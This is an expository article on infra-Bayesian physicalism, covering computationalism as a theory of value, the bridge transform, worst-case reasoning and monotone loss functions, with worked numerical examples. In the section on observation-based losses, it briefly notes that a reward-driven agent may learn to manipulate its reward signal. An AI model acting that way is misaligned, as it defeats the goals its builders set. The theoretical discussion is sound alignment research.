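# Computationalism as a theory of value in infra-Bayesian physicalism

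## Three claims called computationalism, and why an agent might need one

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of ideal agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. An agent is anything that receives observations, chooses actions and has a standard by which some outcomes are worse than others. The theory describes how such an agent would reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Unusually, the agent's preferences are about which computations the universe carries out and what results they give, not about atoms, bodies or planets as such. Kosoy and Appel called this a computationalist stance. Philosophers already used "computationalism" for a claim about minds, and some expositions of the theory now also use it for a claim about existence.

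A program is a finite list of instructions that takes an input and, if it ever finishes, returns an output. The instructions for multiplying two numbers are a program, and so is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from its past observations. A loss function assigns each outcome a number, higher for worse outcomes, which the agent tries to minimize. A hypothesis is a possible description of the world. The agent considers many hypotheses at once and gives more weight to simpler ones. These hypotheses describe the world in such different terms that it is hard to say which terms a loss function should use to describe outcomes.

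### Minds, existence and value

Computationalism about the mind is the oldest of the three claims. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, describes it as the view that the brain's functional organization is computational. People who hold this view usually also accept functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a larger system, whatever its internal constitution. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that injury usually causes, that makes a creature believe its body is damaged and want the feeling to stop, and that makes it wince or moan unless some stronger desire prevents this. In humans the firing of certain nerve fibres may fill this role. If some silicon-based state of a Martian filled it, the Martian would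 be in pain too. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes as the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind.

Hilary Putnam combined functionalism and computationalism about the mind in the 1960s. On his machine-state functionalism, a table of instructions fully specifies how a creature with a mind operates. Each entry specifies the state S′ that the machine goes into, and the output O that it produces, when it is in state S and receives input I. (Putnam came to prefer a version in which the entries give probabilities.) Mental states are the states in the table, and since machines of very different materials can follow the same table, they can have the same mental states, which is known as multiple realizability. Williams points out that neither functionalism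 nor computationalism entails the other. A causal role need not be a computational role, so a functionalist can deny that thinking is computing. Conversely, somebody can hold that the brain computes and still deny that a state's role is what makes it a pain.

Computationalism about existence is much more radical. It is the view that a thing's existence consists in a particular computation being instantiated somewhere in the universe, in any way. Roughly, a computation is instantiated when the physical world encodes its output. The claim seems to be about things inside the universe, and it is less clear how to apply it to the universe that does the encoding.

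Computationalism about value, which Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, is the view that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes or the physical states. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview about the theory, Kosoy told Filan that anyone who accepts it must accept that there is "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan tested this with two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical world and a classical one that contains a computer simulating a quantum world. Filan asked whether Kosoy's kind of loss function could rank one above the other, and Kosoy agreed that, more or less, it could not.

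The claim that minds are computations implies nothing about value. A person who believes it may also care about old forests, or about whether her friends are flesh and blood. If she adds that only minds matter, she reaches a claim about value, but a narrower one than Kosoy and Appel's. Hers confines value to the computations that are minds, whereas an agent of their kind may want nothing but paperclips. Computationalism about value doesn't imply that minds are computations, either. An agent whose only wish is that the universe run a simulation full of paperclips is a computationalist about value, and its wish would make just as much sense if minds were immaterial souls.

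The claim about existence is stronger. If everything that exists is an instantiated computation, then so are minds, and if only what exists can matter, then only instantiated computations can matter. Even a preference for computations instantiated in neurons over those in silicon would be a preference about which computations the universe runs, because on this metaphysics neurons are themselves instantiated computations. The theory of value does not imply the metaphysics, however. Someone can consistently believe in rocks that compute nothing and be indifferent to them, and infra-Bayesian physicalism itself keeps a description of the physical world in every hypothesis while leaving it out of the loss function. So finding the metaphysics incredible is not by itself a reason to reject the theory of value, but the theory still needs its own argument, because functionalism alone is not a reason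 to accept it.

### Computational universes and physical states

That argument depends on a difference between the two parts of a hypothesis. One part concerns programs. Take a finite set of programs and a finite list of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program in the set, and Γ (gamma) is the set of all such assignments. With three programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements. If all three programs finish, one element is correct and the other seven are mathematically false. Γ includes the false ones because an agent with limited computing power does not know in advance which element is correct. In one element 7 × 9 may come to 63, and in another to 16. Some programs never finish and so have no output. Every element of Γ still assigns them one, and Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm because the agent will never come across evidence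 about what such a program returns.

The other part concerns physics. A physical state is a complete description of the world, through all of space and time, in the terms of one hypothesis, and Φ (phi) is the set of these states. If the hypothesis is that the world is a grid of N by N cells, each black or white, over T moments, then Φ contains all 2^(T × N × N) ways of colouring the grid through time. For a hypothesis taken from quantum field theory, the elements of Φ would be histories of fields. Φ can also be coarse, with tennis balls or bacteria as its basic items. Kosoy and Appel allow a different Φ for each hypothesis but use the same Γ for all of them.

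A hypothesis joins the two parts in a single belief about which computational universe goes with which physical state. For example, someone waiting for a computer to run a program is unsure what the program returns and which number will appear on the screen, but she is confident that the two will agree. Such connections contain the information about which computations the world runs, and an operation called the bridge transform extracts it.

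### Knightian uncertainty and the worst case

The joint belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Infra-Bayesianism, the more general theory on which Kosoy and Appel built, uses such sets to represent part of the agent's ignorance as Knightian uncertainty. The agent has no opinion about which distribution is right, and judges each option by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

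Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and the agent can say only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.7. If the agent bets on 0, it loses nothing when the program returns 0 and loses 10 when it returns 1. If it declines the bet, it loses 5 either way. The expected loss from betting is 10 times the probability of a 1, so it is between 2 and 7. The agent judges the bet by its worst case and declines, because 7 is more than 5. An agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.45, would expect to lose 4.5 and would take the bet.

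Averaging instead, Kosoy told Filan, produces an ordinary Bayesian agent again, which has guarantees only where reality matches one of its hypotheses. Their example was a stream of bits, one each day. The even-numbered bits follow a rule that is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent has no idea about the odd-numbered bits and treats them as tosses of a fair coin, although two thirds of them are zeros. This error about the odd bits can keep it from settling on the truth about the even ones. A worst-case agent only needs the true distribution to lie somewhere in its set; its expected loss is then no greater than the worst case it had already allowed for. The drawback is that it is cautious. In the betting example, the gambler does better whenever the true probability of a 1 is below one half.

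This matters more than usual for a physicalist agent, which is part of the world it describes. The agent cannot hold a complete description of a world larger than itself, so it isn't justified in assuming that one of its hypotheses is true. Knightian uncertainty about a program's output also makes it meaningful to ask whether the world runs the program, because an agent already certain of the output could not ask how the world would look if the output were different.

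### Why not value physical states?

Different hypotheses use different sets Φ of possible states of the world, so a loss function defined on one Φ is not defined on another. For example, a function that assigns losses to colourings of a grid assigns none to histories of quantum fields. An agent with that function no longer has a complete set of preferences if it moves from the grid hypothesis to the quantum field hypothesis, or gives some weight to each.

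The difficulty was described before infra-Bayesian physicalism, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). The paper considers an agent that was taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so its goal loses its meaning. The paper's remedy is to translate the goal into the new model. If U assigns a utility (a loss with the sign reversed) to each state of the old model O₀, and φ maps each state of the new model O₁ to a probability distribution over old states, then applying φ and then U assigns a utility to each new state. The map φ should be as close as possible to a perfect correspondence. To find it, one searches for φ and a second map from O₀ to O₁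 that together let each model best match the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will sense.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of a simple search sent each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent's goal became the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would have said it should. But de Blanc called the method ad hoc, defined it only for models with finitely many states, and conceded that it is intractable for large ones.

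Kosoy and Appel have a different objection to translation, which concerns bridge rules. A bridge rule links the basic quantities of a physical theory to something the agent deals with directly, such as the pixels of its camera. Their theory was designed largely to remove such rules, because a hypothesis that contains them is easy to tamper with. An agent that favours simplicity typically halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, and "all pixels black" is a very short phrase in the language of pixels. One hypothesis is that physics carries on as usual until all the pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes a new value. This is only a few bits longer than the hypothesis that physics simply carries on, so the agent has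 to take it seriously. The same hypothesis would be extremely long if it were described in terms of particles, with no special place for the camera.

Suppose, then, that every hypothesis comes with a map from its own Φ to a fixed set of valued things, such as arrangements of paperclips. Paperclips now play the role that pixels did. The hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red becomes simple to describe, only because the agent cares about paperclips. The agent is also open to manipulation. The map is shortest for a world whose microscopic state already encodes an arrangement of paperclips in plain form, so a hypothesis in which another agent has prepared the world that way gains unwarranted weight.

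This counts only partly against de Blanc's map. The structure of the two models determines the translation, which leaves little freedom to pick a convenient one for a given hypothesis. But the fit between the models depends partly on what they predict for the agent's sensors, and the lists of possible sensor readings and movements stay fixed. The translation therefore depends on the agent's own interface, while Kosoy and Appel want a description of the world in which that interface has no special status.

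One could instead define losses on the agent's observations alone, since the set of possible observations does not change when the physics does. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, works this way. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. Kosoy complained to Filan that such an agent cannot care about a person who suffers out of its sight.

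Γ has none of these defects. A program's output does not depend on whether the world consists of fields or strings, so a loss function over computations has the same domain under every hypothesis. It also covers what nobody observes. If a person's suffering is a computation, whether the world runs it does not depend on anyone watching. Kosoy and Appel's loss function therefore takes two arguments, the computational universe and the facts about it that the physical world determines, and no physical state appears in it.

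This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of candidates, and it does not prove that computations are the only domain that all hypotheses could share. An agent that wants paperclips still needs some model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and its loss function has to refer to the programs that simulate that model. But the model now enters only once, in the loss function, instead of entering every hypothesis separately, where it could distort what the agent believes. The argument also concerns only what an agent can pursue steadily while its theory of physics changes. A person who prefers a real forest to a simulated one, and who is content to rethink her values if physics surprises her, can accept this argument and keep her preference. Kosoy called the computationalist answer "radical" when presenting it to Filan.

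### The theory in one sentence

According to computationalism as a theory of value, how bad a world is depends only on which computations it runs and what they output. Anyone who holds this view has to say when a physical object runs a computation, which Williams calls the implementation question. If rocks and pails of water run every program, the view makes all worlds equally good. A holder of the view also has to say which computation an object runs, which Williams calls the interpretation question, and when two runs are of the same computation. If a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is not obvious whether it runs its program once or twice, or whether an agent should care. If some computations count for more than others, the theory also needs a way to set their weights. The view already implies that the material running a computation makes no difference in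 itself, which anyone who thinks minds require living tissue will dispute.

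## When the universe counts as running a computation

Kosoy's informal test, as described to Filan, is that the universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a program returns 0 or 1 and a computer prints the result on its screen. If the program had returned the other digit, the screen would look different, so the universe runs the program. If nobody ever switched the computer on or worked out the answer another way, the world would look the same whichever digit was correct, so there would be no reason to say that the program is running.

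The test is only whether the computation's result makes a difference to the world. It doesn't require chips, electricity or steps of calculation. So 7 × 9 is instantiated when someone types it into a working calculator, and also when a gardener plants seven rows of nine bulbs, because the number of bulbs in the bed is the product. It would be more accurate to say that the universe encodes the computation's output than that it runs the computation.

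A program's output is a mathematical fact, so it can't differ between possible worlds, just as there is no possible world in which 7 × 9 is 16. Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore applies the test to the agent's joint belief about outputs and physical states. To suppose that the output is 0, the agent keeps only the part of this belief that gives no probability to any other output, and looks at what that part implies about physics. It then does the same for 1 and compares the results.

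Kosoy's example for Filan was an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. The program is the agent's own source code, the input is the sight of a red room, and the output is which hand to raise. If a hypothesis implies that the physical world would look different depending on that output, then the world it describes runs the agent's code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This prediction doesn't require a bridge rule that says where the agent's eyes are.

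### Contributions and ultracontributions

The bridge transform is the mathematical version of the informal test. It works on sets of contributions, whereas the betting example used sets of probability distributions. A contribution on a finite set X gives each element of X a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to at most 1 rather than exactly 1. On the set {heads, tails}, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) are both contributions, but only (0.5, 0.5) is a probability distribution.

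An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. Closed means it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. Convex means it contains every weighted average of its members. Downward closed means that if it contains a contribution, it also contains whatever results from lowering some of the weights, so every ultracontribution contains the contribution that gives zero to everything. Kosoy and Appel also require a hypothesis to contain at least one full probability distribution.

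If losses are never negative, the extra members with lowered weights cannot raise the worst-case expected loss. The set includes them because of how the agent makes suppositions. To suppose that an output is 0, the agent deletes the weight on every other output and does not rescale the remainder. The remaining weights may sum to less than 1, but the result still belongs to the set.

### The two conditions

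The input to the bridge transform is a joint belief Θ, an ultracontribution over Γ × Φ. Its members spread weight over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. The output, Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution over Γ × 2^Γ × Φ, where 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. Its members spread weight over triples (y, α, x), where α represents the manifest facts as the set of computational universes consistent with what the physical world encodes. For a single program that returns 0 or 1, α = {0} means the world encodes the answer 0, and α = {0, 1} means it encodes nothing about the answer.

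Br(Θ) consists of all the contributions over triples that meet two conditions.

- **Support condition.** A contribution may put weight on a triple (y, α, x) only if y belongs to α.
- **Replacement condition.** Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In every triple, replace y by s(y) and leave α and x as they are. Discard the weight of each triple in which s(y) lies outside α, and then delete α from the triples that remain. The result must belong to Θ, and this must hold for every choice of s.

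The support condition excludes any world that encodes a wrong answer. The triple (0, {1}, x) fails this condition because the program returns 0, but the physical world is consistent only with 1.

Under the replacement condition, two computational universes cannot count as indistinguishable if the agent's belief implies that they can be distinguished physically. In the example of the computer with the screen, the agent does not know which digit the program returns but is certain that the screen shows it. Consider the triple (0, {0, 1}, screen shows 0), which means that the world leaves the output open although the screen shows it. If s swaps 0 and 1, nothing is discarded, because 1 belongs to {0, 1}, and the result is the pair (1, screen shows 0). The agent's belief excludes this pair, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, screen shows 0) passes, so the program is instantiated. If s leaves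 0 alone, the result is (0, screen shows 0), which the belief allows. If s sends 0 to 1, the weight disappears because 1 lies outside {0}, and the zero contribution always belongs to Θ.

The condition also prevents the transform from adding anything to the original belief about physics or mathematics. If s changes nothing, no weight disappears, and deleting α must give back something that was already in Θ. Kosoy and Appel's companion post of proofs, *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, shows that deleting α from the whole output gives back Θ exactly.

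If the computer stays switched off, the only physical state is a dark screen. The triple (0, {0, 1}, dark) passes, as expected, because swapping the digits gives (1, dark), which the belief allows. But (0, {0}, dark) passes too, again because any s either leaves the 0 alone or sends it outside α. The proofs show that setting α = {y} is permitted for every belief and any number of programs. For the dark screen, then, the transform is consistent with the program not running but does not imply it.

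### One program in a noisy world

Many physical traces are unreliable. Suppose the agent's hypothesis describes only a lamp that is either green or red. If the program returns 0, the lamp is green with probability 0.8 and red with probability 0.2. If it returns 1, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The remaining 0.5 is the overlap, which one finds by taking the smaller probability for each colour: 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.5 uses the overlap to split each distribution into a part that ignores the program and a part that displays its output:

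- (0.8, 0.2) = 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.5 × (1, 0)
- (0.3, 0.7) = 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.5 × (0, 1)

The lamp behaves as if a fair coin decided whether it works. Half the time its colour is random and does not depend on the program, and the other half it is green for 0 and red for 1. The proposition also implies that no such split can have a displaying part smaller than the total variation distance.

Proposition 2.6 shows that the bridge transform agrees. The highest probability it allows for the program being uninstantiated is one minus the distance, which is again 0.5. A contribution that reaches this figure, for the case in which the program returns 0, has three triples:

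| Output y | Manifest facts α | Lamp x | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | green | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | red | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0} | green | 0.5 |

If s leaves 0 unchanged, deleting α gives 0.8 for green and 0.2 for red, as the belief requires. If s sends 0 to 1, the last row disappears and the others become 0.3 for (1, green) and 0.2 for (1, red). The belief allows up to 0.3 and 0.7 for these, so the contribution is allowed. The weight in the top row cannot be any higher. If it were 0.4, for example, sending 0 to 1 would put 0.4 on (1, green), where the belief allows only 0.3.

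The distance and its complement are equal only because of the numbers in this example. If the distributions were (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), the distance would be 0.1, and the probability that the program is not running could be as high as 0.9. If the lamp were always green for 0 and always red for 1, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

The distance depends only on probabilities. If one output moves a single electron slightly to the left and the other moves it slightly to the right, and Φ distinguishes the two positions, the distance is 1 and the program counts as fully instantiated. Kosoy and Appel noticed that this creates a discontinuity when Φ is a continuum. In a series of hypotheses where the two outputs lead to ever closer physical results, the program is certainly running in every hypothesis, but it need not be running in the limit, where the results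 coincide. With finite sets, a small change in the joint belief makes only a small change in the transform.

### Facts that fall short of an output

With several programs, α can contain more information than which ones are running, though in the simple case that is all it contains. Suppose an agent raises its left or right hand on seeing a red room or a green room. One program determines what it does on red and another what it does on green, so Γ has four elements, one for each combination of outputs. If the agent sees only the red room and raises its left hand, the largest possible α contains the two elements with "left on red", one with "left on green" and the other with "right on green". The output on red is the same in both elements, while both outputs on green remain possible. In Kosoy and Appel's terms, the program for red is realized and the program for green is not.

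Two programs, P and Q, each return 0 or 1, and the world contains only a lamp, which is lit exactly when P and Q agree. The agent is certain of this connection but has no opinion about what the programs return. Suppose both return 0, so the lamp is lit. The largest α that passes is {(0,0), (1,1)}. Replacing (0,0) with (1,1) while the lamp stays lit is consistent with the agent's belief, because the programs still agree. If α also contained (0,1), the replacement would combine (0,1) with a lit lamp, which the belief excludes.

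The world encodes neither output, because P and Q each return 0 in one element of α and 1 in the other. But α has two elements instead of four, so the world does encode a relation between them. The informal test gives conflicting verdicts here. If Q's output stayed fixed, a different output from P would switch the lamp off, which suggests that P is running. But an agent that knows nothing about Q expects that the lamp may be lit or dark whichever output it supposes P returns, which suggests that P isn't running. Using α avoids having to choose between these verdicts, because α records exactly what the world determines about the outputs. If a further lamp shows that Q returned 0, then α shrinks to {(0,0)} and both programs are instantiated.

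The list of programs also affects the description. If we add a third program, E, that checks whether P and Q agree, it returns "yes" in both remaining elements, so the world encodes E's output. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding a program whose output the agent can derive from the others changes the result of the transform only by filling in the derived output. Adding E doesn't change the physical situation, even though only the longer list includes a program whose output the world encodes.

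A single program can be partly instantiated too, if it has more than two possible outputs. For example, someone who estimates that a long sum is between 400 and 500 leaves a trace in the world that rules out most answers without singling one out.

### Finer descriptions reveal more

The transform can't be used to show that a program is absent, because Kosoy and Appel designed it so that learning more would only narrow the possibilities.

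One way for an agent to learn more is to become less uncertain while describing the world in the same terms. By Proposition 2.9, if a belief Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂). For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a lamp is wired to a computer must allow for the possibility that the program leaves no trace. If it learns that the lamp reliably shows the program's output, it can rule that out.

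An agent can also move to a more detailed description. Suppose one hypothesis describes only the outside of a sealed box, and another also describes a memory chip inside that stores a program's output. The outside looks the same whatever the output is. By Proposition 2.10, if we apply the transform to the detailed belief and then discard the detail, every resulting possibility is already among those the transform gives for the coarse belief. The detailed belief implies that the program is certainly running, so the transform of the coarse belief must include that possibility, even though nothing on the outside of the box suggests it.

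Any description of the world might omit details that contain a computation. For any belief and any program, one can add a memory chip that stores the program's output, and ignoring the chip then gives back the original belief. Any transform that satisfies Proposition 2.10 and counts a stored output as instantiated must therefore allow for every program to be running in every world. This is why α = {y} always passes. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that they had to choose between a test that can sometimes rule out a program and a test that closer inspection never contradicts. They chose the second. Kosoy told Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields may be a coarse picture of something finer that contains computations nobody suspects.

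As a result, the transform gives an informative upper probability only for a computation not being instantiated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post that applies the transform to a quantum toy model, notes that the highest probability of a given history being instantiated is always 1, so it studies the highest probability of the history not being instantiated. In the lamp example, these upper probabilities are 1 and 0.5. They need not add up to 1, because they come from different members of the set.

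More detail doesn't always reveal more computation. Suppose the finer description adds the path of every photon that leaves the lamp, and the paths depend on the program only through the lamp's colour. Once the colour is given, filling in the paths doesn't require evaluating a program. The finer description then gives exactly the same manifest facts as the coarse one (Proposition 2.11).

An agent can also lose information about a program's output by mixing two hypotheses. Under one, a screen shows the output, and under the other it shows the opposite digit. The program runs under both. In an equal mixture, however, the screen may show 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the program returns, so the digit no longer reveals the output. If the physical state also records which hypothesis is true, the output can be decoded from the digit. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each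 hypothesis separately before combining the results.

A test that cannot rule out a program restricts what an agent can coherently want. Partly for that reason, a later version of the theory uses a different transform, which roughly keeps only the contributions with the largest sets α and what the replacement step produces from them. A program that leaves no trace then counts as absent. However, Proposition 2.9 no longer holds, because additional knowledge can produce a possibility that the agent had ruled out. In the dark screen example, an agent with no idea of the output now concludes that the program is not running. If it then learns, by pure mathematics, that the output is 0, it concludes under the new transform that the program is running.

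### Why an ordinary Bayesian gets no useful answer

A reader asked Kosoy whether ordinary probability theory could be used instead. Kosoy replied that the transform degenerates for an ordinary Bayesian agent, so that "more or less" all programs are always running.

The replacement condition explains this. Suppose the screen is dark and the agent, instead of having Knightian uncertainty, gives each output a probability of exactly 0.5. Its belief contains only that distribution and anything obtained by lowering its weights. Putting weight 0.5 on each of (0, {0, 1}, dark) and (1, {0, 1}, dark) would express that the program is not running. Let s send both outputs to 0. Nothing is discarded, so all the weight ends up on (0, dark). The belief allows that pair a weight of at most 0.5, so the condition fails even though the program has left no trace.

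The same thing happens with any single distribution. If s sends every computational universe to a particular one, y′, then all the weight on sets α that contain y′ lands on y′, so that weight cannot exceed the probability the agent gives to y′. Summing these bounds over every y′ in Γ counts the weight on each α once for each of its elements, and the total cannot exceed 1 because the agent's probabilities add up to 1. A contribution whose own weights also add up to 1 therefore cannot put any weight on a set α with two or more elements, so every program is instantiated. Contributions with a smaller total can still include larger sets, which is presumably why Kosoy added "more or less".

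Knightian uncertainty allows the program to go uninstantiated. The gambler in the earlier example could say only that the probability of a 1 was between 0.2 and 0.7. If the screen is dark, sending everything to 1 may put as much as 0.7 on that output, and sending everything to 0 may put as much as 0.8 on 0. These limits add up to 1.5, which exceeds 1 by 0.5. A contribution whose weights add up to 1 can therefore leave the program uninstantiated with probability up to 0.5, the width of the gambler's range. This maximum falls to zero if the range shrinks to a point and rises to 1 if the gambler has no opinion at all.

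### Whether the answer depends on who asks

If an agent is certain of a mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as manifest in every physical state. For example, if the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, the universe always counts as running the computation 2 + 2. This looks like a serious flaw, because the theory is meant to give the observer no special role, yet what the universe runs seems to depend on what the agent knows.

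Kosoy and Appel raised the objection themselves and gave a tentative answer. The agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a hypothesis that includes some fact, its memory encodes the fact and the world contains a trace of it. A second agent that understands how the first one reasons must agree that if the first learns the hypothesis, the fact is manifest. This answer works best for worlds that contain the agent. But an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 can also consider a world with no one in it. The transform counts the sum as instantiated there too, even though no memory in that world encodes it. Kosoy and Appel said it would be interesting to build a more formal theory of this.

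The transform also does not check whether the joint belief connects physical objects with programs in a reasonable way. It derives the consequences of a belief that connects a lamp with a program, and it would do the same for a belief that connects a rock with every program. The agent's preference for simple hypotheses is meant to keep such beliefs in check.

### How well supported the definition is

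Kosoy and Appel wrote that most of the transform's justification comes from its mathematical properties. They did not derive it from a prior analysis of what running a program means. They also prove that the manifest facts lose nothing that matters, in the sense that treating α as the physical state and applying the transform again gives the same manifest facts. They check the definition against the standard picture, in which an agent and its environment are separate and only exchange actions and observations. In that setting, the instantiated runs of the agent's code are exactly the histories that occur, as in the case of the red and green rooms.

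These are good signs, but they don't show that the definition is the only one with these properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the replacement condition's use of arbitrary functions from Γ to Γ not fully principled, because such functions ignore the division into separate programs and can scramble the outputs of unrelated ones all at once. The post's results rely mainly on the fact that, for any two elements of Γ, some function takes one to the other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

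That post is also the hardest test of the transform so far. Its toy agent acts on a quantum system and records its observations on a memory tape. The joint belief includes complete uncertainty about the agent's policy. For each policy, it gives every measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. The post shows by counterexample that the transform's upper probability that a history is uninstantiated need not equal the textbook probability that the history does not occur. It proves a weaker result, that this upper probability is close to 1 for observations that are very unlikely by the textbook rule and close to 0 for very likely ones. The agent can also be instantiated on two incompatible histories at once, so the resulting picture of the world resembles the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

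## The loss function over computational facts

An agent needs a loss for each possibility to act on the belief that the bridge transform produces. Kosoy and Appel define the loss function on pairs (y, α) in which the computational universe y belongs to the set α of manifest facts. For the agent that sees a red or green room and raises its left or right hand, Γ has four elements. Each element belongs to 8 of the 16 subsets of Γ, so the loss function assigns 4 × 8 = 32 numbers. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the pairs in which its code follows that policy and finds the highest expected loss its belief allows. It then chooses the policy that minimizes this value.

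The loss function needs both of its arguments, y and α. A program that simulates a person in pain has the same output whether or not anything runs it, so if losses depended only on y, they would be the same whether or not the world contained the pain. If losses depended only on α, the agent could not care about facts that nothing in the world encodes. Suppose a faulty calculator shows 16 for 7 × 9 and nothing in the world encodes the right answer. Then α contains universes where the product is 16 and others where it is 63, and only y determines whether the calculator was wrong.

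However, the agent cannot be confident about outputs that nothing encodes. If its belief allows the pair (0, {0, 1}) with certainty, the replacement condition means it also allows (1, {0, 1}). Worst-case reasoning then assigns the program whichever output the agent likes less.

### The red room and the green room

Kosoy used a simple selfish agent to explain the main restriction on loss functions to a reader. The agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. Let R be the program that computes what the agent does on seeing red, and G the program for green. The universe may run neither, only R, only G, or both. These four cases give the sets of manifest facts α∅, α_R, α_G and α_RG. The set is larger when fewer programs run.

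The monotonicity principle requires that L(y, α) be no greater than L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′. Here it amounts to four inequalities:

- L(α∅) ≥ L(α_R) and L(α∅) ≥ L(α_G)
- L(α_R) ≥ L(α_RG) and L(α_G) ≥ L(α_RG)

So running neither program must be the worst case and running both must be the best, though ties are possible. The principle doesn't determine whether red is better than green, or how different outputs rank, so the agent may have a strong preference about which hand it raises.

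Kosoy's example leaves out partial facts. Of the 15 non-empty subsets of Γ, nine each correspond to a list of programs that ran and their outputs. The other six contain other information, such as the fact that the agent would raise the same hand in both rooms. A world that encodes only this fact can be no worse than one that encodes nothing, and no better than one that encodes both outputs.

### A wish that a program not run

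The first column of losses below satisfies the inequalities. The second column is for an agent that likes red and dislikes green. It violates two of the inequalities because green alone has a higher loss than nothing (9 against 5), and adding green to red raises the loss from 1 to 6.

| Programs running | Likes both rooms | Dislikes green | Dislikes green, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 9 |
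| R only | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| G only | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The last column shows how the second agent actually evaluates each situation. Under the 2021 transform, it can never rule out that more programs are running than it can detect, so it replaces each loss with the highest loss among all the situations in which at least as much is running. For "R only" those losses are 1 and 6, so the loss becomes 6. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1 shows that this replacement never changes an expected loss, for any loss function. Only red makes a difference in the last column, so the agent's dislike of green has disappeared. The first agent's losses would stay the same, because each is already the highest among the situations in which at least as much is running.

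Suppose that raising the left hand in the red room keeps a door shut, and raising the right hand opens it, so that the universe also runs the agent's code on the green room. The agent that dislikes green should keep the door shut, because its loss is 1 if the door stays shut and 6 if it opens. But its worst-case loss is 6 whichever hand it raises, so if its left arm is sore and raising it adds 0.5 to the loss, the agent opens the door. Kosoy told Filan that the worst case is always that the unwanted program runs, and "there's nothing you can do about it".

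An agent can have any loss function, but this transform makes it behave as if the function were monotone, so monotonicity is not a separate claim about what is valuable. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a man enjoying his life and the other a person who wishes not to exist. The agent can welcome the first and be indifferent to the second, but it can't oppose the second.

### A loss function for a selfish agent

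In the standard picture, where agent and environment are separate, a selfish agent's loss function assigns a loss to each destiny, a complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to some final time. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 turns this into a loss function on pairs (y, α).

The first step is to find the experienced histories. A history is a sequence of actions and observations that may stop early. It counts as experienced if the world runs the agent's code at every stage and the code produces the recorded actions. A simulation in which the agent wakes up with false memories does not count. A history in which the agent's computer outputs results that are false under y does not count either.

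Each experienced history then receives the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the agent's overall loss is the smallest of these figures. In symbols, with X for the set of experienced histories and ℓ for the original loss function:

L(y, α) = min over h in X of (max over destinies d that continue h of ℓ(d))

Suppose the agent lives for two days and sees one room each day. Its losses are 0 for red then red, 3 for red then green, 5 for green then red, and 8 for green then green. One copy sees a red room and dies that night. Its worst continuation would have been a green room, so its history has a loss of 3. Another copy sees green and then red, for a loss of 5. The overall loss is the smaller of the two, 3, and a further copy that saw two green rooms would not change it.

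If the first copy had lived, its second room would have brought the loss to 0 or left it at 3, so death is never better than continuing. The best-off copy determines the loss, so once one copy has had two red rooms, nothing that happens to the others matters to this agent. Kosoy and Appel used a related point to explain why an agent typically gives little attention to hypotheses in which it has very many copies. If almost every history happens whatever the agent does, its policy barely affects the loss.

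If there is only one copy of the agent and it lives to the end, the construction agrees with the standard picture, and the agent's loss is that of its destiny. Kosoy and Appel also prove that each policy has the same expected loss in both settings if the environment responds only to what the agent actually does and nobody simulates the agent in situations that never arise. If somebody does, the simulated run counts as an experience, and the two losses can differ.

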